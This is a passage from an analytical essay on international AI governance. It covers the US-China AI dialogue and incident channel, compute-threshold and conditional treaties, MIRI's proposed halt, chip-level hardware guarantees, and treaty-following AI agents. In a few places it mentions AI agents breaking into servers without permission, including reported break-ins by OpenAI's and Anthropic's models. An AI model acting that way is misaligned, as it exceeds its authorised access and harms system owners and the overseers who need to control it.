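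Governments have also signed one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention of 2024, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it that September. It exempts national security. Each party may either apply the treaty's rules to private companies, which build the most capable models, or take "other appropriate measures". The drafters won the support of the main Western governments partly by letting each decide how much the treaty would require of its own industry.

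### A dialogue with two names

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI under this arrangement in September 2026, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

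| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said that President Trump and President Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Chinese government kept writing "AI", and its foreign ministry spokesman spoke of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

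Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. A government that wanted to keep an embarrassing failure secret could therefore argue that the channel did not apply because the system involved was not superintelligent. As long as American officials use the word for all AI, nobody is likely to take that argument seriously. The difference in names probably has more to do with domestic audiences than with duties.

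US Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the American side of the US-China AI dialogue, said on 10 November that the talks should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the next round for 27 November (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). On 24 November, Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month.

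As of early December, no available report confirms whether the governments held, postponed or cancelled the meeting. The wording would make a missed deadline hard to prove. Bessent had said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit on 18 and 19 November, would advance the dialogue. Either side could therefore count the Shenzhen meeting as the "exchange". United Daily News gives the original deadline as the fourth quarter, which would give the governments until the end of December.

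### What counts as an incident

The US-China channel for AI incidents could matter more than the meetings, but the governments have to decide when to use it. They had not settled the details as of mid-November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* includes several suggestions for when to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent entering websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

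Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese university's server, copies nothing and leaves. The United States would have to report it under Triolo's trigger but not under Chan's. If the two governments agree only to report "serious" incidents, each will decide for itself what counts as serious. Each also has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting an incident would show its rival what its companies' models can do. Triolo says the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. He also points out that neither government can report incidents it does not know about, so both first need domestic rules that require large AI companies to report serious incidents to them.

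A second understanding is even looser. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or how much human involvement would be enough.

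The word "involved" covers both an officer who spends an hour checking a target and one who approves a machine's list in seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That earlier understanding was easier to apply. The new one covers far more decisions, but nobody outside the talks can check its terms.

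Other countries are not part of these talks. China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, while Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations will allow.

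### A treaty that waits for a trigger

Most proposals for a stricter agreement limit the computing power used to train a model. Only a few firms make the chips, so inspectors may be able to track them, and models trained with more operations tend to be more capable. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is precise, but agreeing on the number is harder. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Most also expect to revise the number, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power.

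Scholefield and colleagues propose a two-stage conditional treaty. Any developer that trained a model above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of the model, its security against theft and the developer's risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. States would agree in advance to stop under certain conditions, and could continue development until those conditions were met.

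The first trigger is a number, but "unacceptable" is vague, and existing tests do not make it much clearer. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions very well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

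The effect of an unclear result depends on who bears the burden of proof. Training continues if the institutes must show that a model is dangerous, but stops if the developer must show that it is safe, as Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose. Miotti and Wasil accept that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions, so a strict version of the rule would stop nearly all training above the threshold. A treaty that left the burden of proof open would postpone the question most likely to divide its members.

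It also matters whose institute decides. The most revealing tests need deep access to a model and often a security clearance, and governments may grant these only to their own institute. Members would then have to accept one another's results, which is close to letting each party judge itself. American officials would judge American models, and China, which has no official national institute, would have to choose one of several bodies that do similar work.

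The proposals rely mostly on trade to attract outsiders. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos suggest offering members market access and a share of AI's benefits. Robert Trager and colleagues would have an international body certify countries that meet its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This works like Nordhaus's climate club and shares its weakness, because the loss from restricted trade may stay the same while the value of an unrestricted AI model grows.

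The conditional design makes joining easy, since members give up little until the institutes order a pause. They must then make the whole sacrifice at once, probably when the model in question looks most valuable. A government could leave at that point, as Russia's neighbours left the landmine convention, and a pause that one leading country ignores may not last long in the others.

Maas and Villalobos favour starting with deliberately looser terms, in a framework convention that sets a broad aim and leaves the detailed duties to later protocols, as the 1992 climate convention did. They recognise that such a text may stay too broad, so they want it to list the future protocols with a timetable for negotiating them. The timetable would set a date for replacing the vague terms, though the ministers in Seoul had also set themselves a date for proposals.

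### A halt that covers everyone

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement that would stop progress towards superintelligent AI without waiting for a trigger, possibly for decades, while leaving existing AI systems in use. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California whose researchers believe that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods.

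Under one proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring. The ban would cover new models as large as some that companies have already released, such as DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and no one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

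If each chip manages 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, a hidden cluster of sixteen would need roughly four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about two weeks to reach 10²². The cap therefore does much more to prevent the forbidden runs than to catch the smaller ones that need approval.

The limits on research are less exact. The coalition would restrict work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues want these bans to be narrow, but a hospital and a secret project could both use a method that trains models more cheaply. Somebody would have to decide such cases, and the council that governs the agreement would at first have only two members, the United States and China, neither of which could outvote the other.

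Scher and colleagues treat outsiders as a threat to the whole plan. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. So the draft offers security and access to AI infrastructure to those who join. Those who refuse would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, the coalition would disrupt the outsider's project, which could mean anything from sabotage to armed force.

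A small state that left would presumably also face these measures. They would have little effect on the United States or China, since either could withstand sanctions and veto any action by the UN Security Council. Between these two, the agreement would have to be self-enforcing, with each monitoring the other's chips and keeping the option of restarting its own programme. The draft would also impose duties on states that never accepted them. Unless the coalition obtained the Security Council's authority, this would conflict with the ordinary rule that a treaty does not bind states without their consent.

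Governments have shown little sign of accepting any of this. The draft would end the United States' lead, let foreign inspectors into some of its most sensitive buildings, and hurt investors. TechRadar reports that after Shenzhen, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their advantage over China.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but argue that leaders may change their minds quickly and will then need a prepared text. They describe stages that would lead from present policy to the full agreement. They also argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would far exceed the risk governments tolerate from nuclear plants, and warn that waiting makes verification harder because chips spread and algorithms improve.

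This is a good reason to draft the text now, but it does not show that major powers would comply. Whether they would depends heavily on what they believe. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone has nothing to gain by building it first and hardly needs a threat of punishment. A government that thinks it could control the system sees an enormous advantage in building it first. If one leading power holds the first belief and the other holds the second, monitoring would show the first that it was falling behind but would not stop the second from continuing to build.

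### How much the first defector gains

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether designers could make breaching an agreement less rewarding, whereas better enforcement usually means catching a breach sooner or punishing it harder. A hardware-enabled guarantee is a feature of an AI chip that can prove what the chip has computed or block forbidden computations. The paper compares possible agreements by how much a state would gain by breaking them first.

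In a verification agreement, the chips give the other parties reliable evidence of how their owner uses them. In a ruleset agreement, the chips enforce the rules themselves and accept new rules only if they carry the right cryptographic signatures. In the earlier compliance model, the temptation g could reach 8.1 before parties broke the precise agreement, but only 2.7 before they broke the vague one.

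Suppose rivals need five months to notice a breach and respond, and each month of unopposed training is worth 1 to the state that cheats. If the chips only report, the state can start forbidden training on the first day, so its gain, g, is 5. If the chips enforce the rules and the state needs four months to defeat the locks, it gets only one month of unopposed training, so g is 1. This assumes that the remaining parties can sign an update that unlocks their own chips. The precise agreement holds in both cases, but the vague one holds only in the second.

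Hardware locks on chips could make up for some vagueness elsewhere in a treaty. But a chip cannot enforce "responsible" training, so the parties would need exact wording for whatever they wanted the hardware to control. They would also have to agree on who holds the signing keys, because whoever holds them could rewrite the chips' rules and shut down a rival's computers.

The analysis concludes that a comprehensive agreement could be stable under reasonable assumptions about what states want and how likely a catastrophe is. The hardest assumption to meet may be that nearly all chips are the special ones. A defector could use a large stock of older chips, which have no locks, and an outsider could make its own chips without them. In November Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could legally buy because China was trying to build its own supply, though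 he thought China was many years behind.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments may come to rely on AI agents for much of their work, including intelligence and military planning. *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states agree to use agents that follow their government's instructions but refuse any that would breach a particular treaty. If the other parties could verify which agent a government was running, the government could not replace it the way a minister can replace an official who refuses to sign an unlawful order.

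An agent that refuses to break a treaty could help a lot when the duty is clear. Under the river treaty with a limit of 60, country C's agent would refuse to keep the factories running at 75, and the other countries would not have to catch C afterwards. If the treaty only forbids "harmful" pollution, the agent has to decide what counts as harmful before it can refuse anything.

If C trains its own agent, it will probably learn C's reading and let the factories run until 80. Likewise, an American agent in 1966 might have approved tear gas under the Geneva Protocol, while a Hungarian one might have refused it. The parties could tell all their agents to apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation. But Canfil's lawyers often disagreed about the same imprecise text, so agents following the same rules might still reach different answers.

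A shared AI agent would give the parties a single interpretation of the treaty, as a joint body would. But the parties would then argue over the agent's training, because whoever chose the data could settle clauses that the negotiators had left open. The parties could instead require their agents to follow the rulings of a named court or joint commission. In urgent cases the agents would still have to act before any ruling, so the treaty would need a default. Refusing instructions whenever the text is unclear would make a vague treaty very strict, while following them would mean the treaty restrained almost nobody.

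Negotiators could also use agents to expose a vague clause before anyone signs, by testing a proposed agent on a thousand hypothetical cases and seeing which instructions it refuses. In the river case, that might prevent the agreement, as any attempt to define "harmful" would.

The approach would not restrict outsiders' agents, and a state that legally withdrew could presumably instruct its agents to ignore the treaty. The approach also depends on developers being able to make an agent reliably respect a limit, which the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models put in doubt.

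### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, asks whether countries should make lasting agreements about advanced AI before they know who will come out ahead. The idea resembles Rawls's "veil of ignorance", under which people choose fair rules because they do not know what position they will hold.

Suppose two countries are racing to build a decisive technology that is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If they cooperate, they avoid the cost of the race and get 60 each. If each is equally likely to win, racing is worth 50 on average, so both prefer to sign an agreement. If one country's chance of winning later rises to 80 percent, racing is worth 80 to it and it will no longer accept 60. An agreement is no longer possible once either country's chance passes 60 percent.

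Uncertainty about outcomes is different from vagueness. "Each country receives half of the computing power" is a fairly exact promise even if nobody knows which country will have to give some up, but "Each country receives a fair share" would still be vague after everyone knew who had won. Uncertainty about outcomes can lead rivals to accept the same clear terms, whereas vague terms let them sign without agreeing to the same thing.

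Signing early but with vague terms would lose much of the advantage of signing early. If the countries promised only a fair share, the one that pulled ahead could decide that 80 percent was fair. An early agreement therefore needs definite terms more than most agreements do, but the parties will find them hard to write because they do not yet know what the technology will do. A limit on training operations, for example, may mean little once developers find a cheaper method. General terms may last longer, as the satellite experiment suggested, but someone still has to apply them.

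The main argument against making such agreements permanent is that people who know little may set the wrong rules, and later generations would have to live with them. A clause requiring the parties to review the terms every five years would let them correct mistakes, but it would also reopen the bargaining after the stronger country knew it was stronger.

A country that signs early can still be tempted to leave later. The country whose chance has risen to 80 percent would gain 20 on average by abandoning the agreement, so the others would still need verification, locks or some form of retaliation to keep it in.

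The argument also depends on the rivals agreeing about the odds. If each believes it has a 65 percent chance of winning, both will refuse to sign, although they cannot both be right. VOA quotes McGuire as saying that the United States is ahead in AI and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which he thinks makes cooperation harder.
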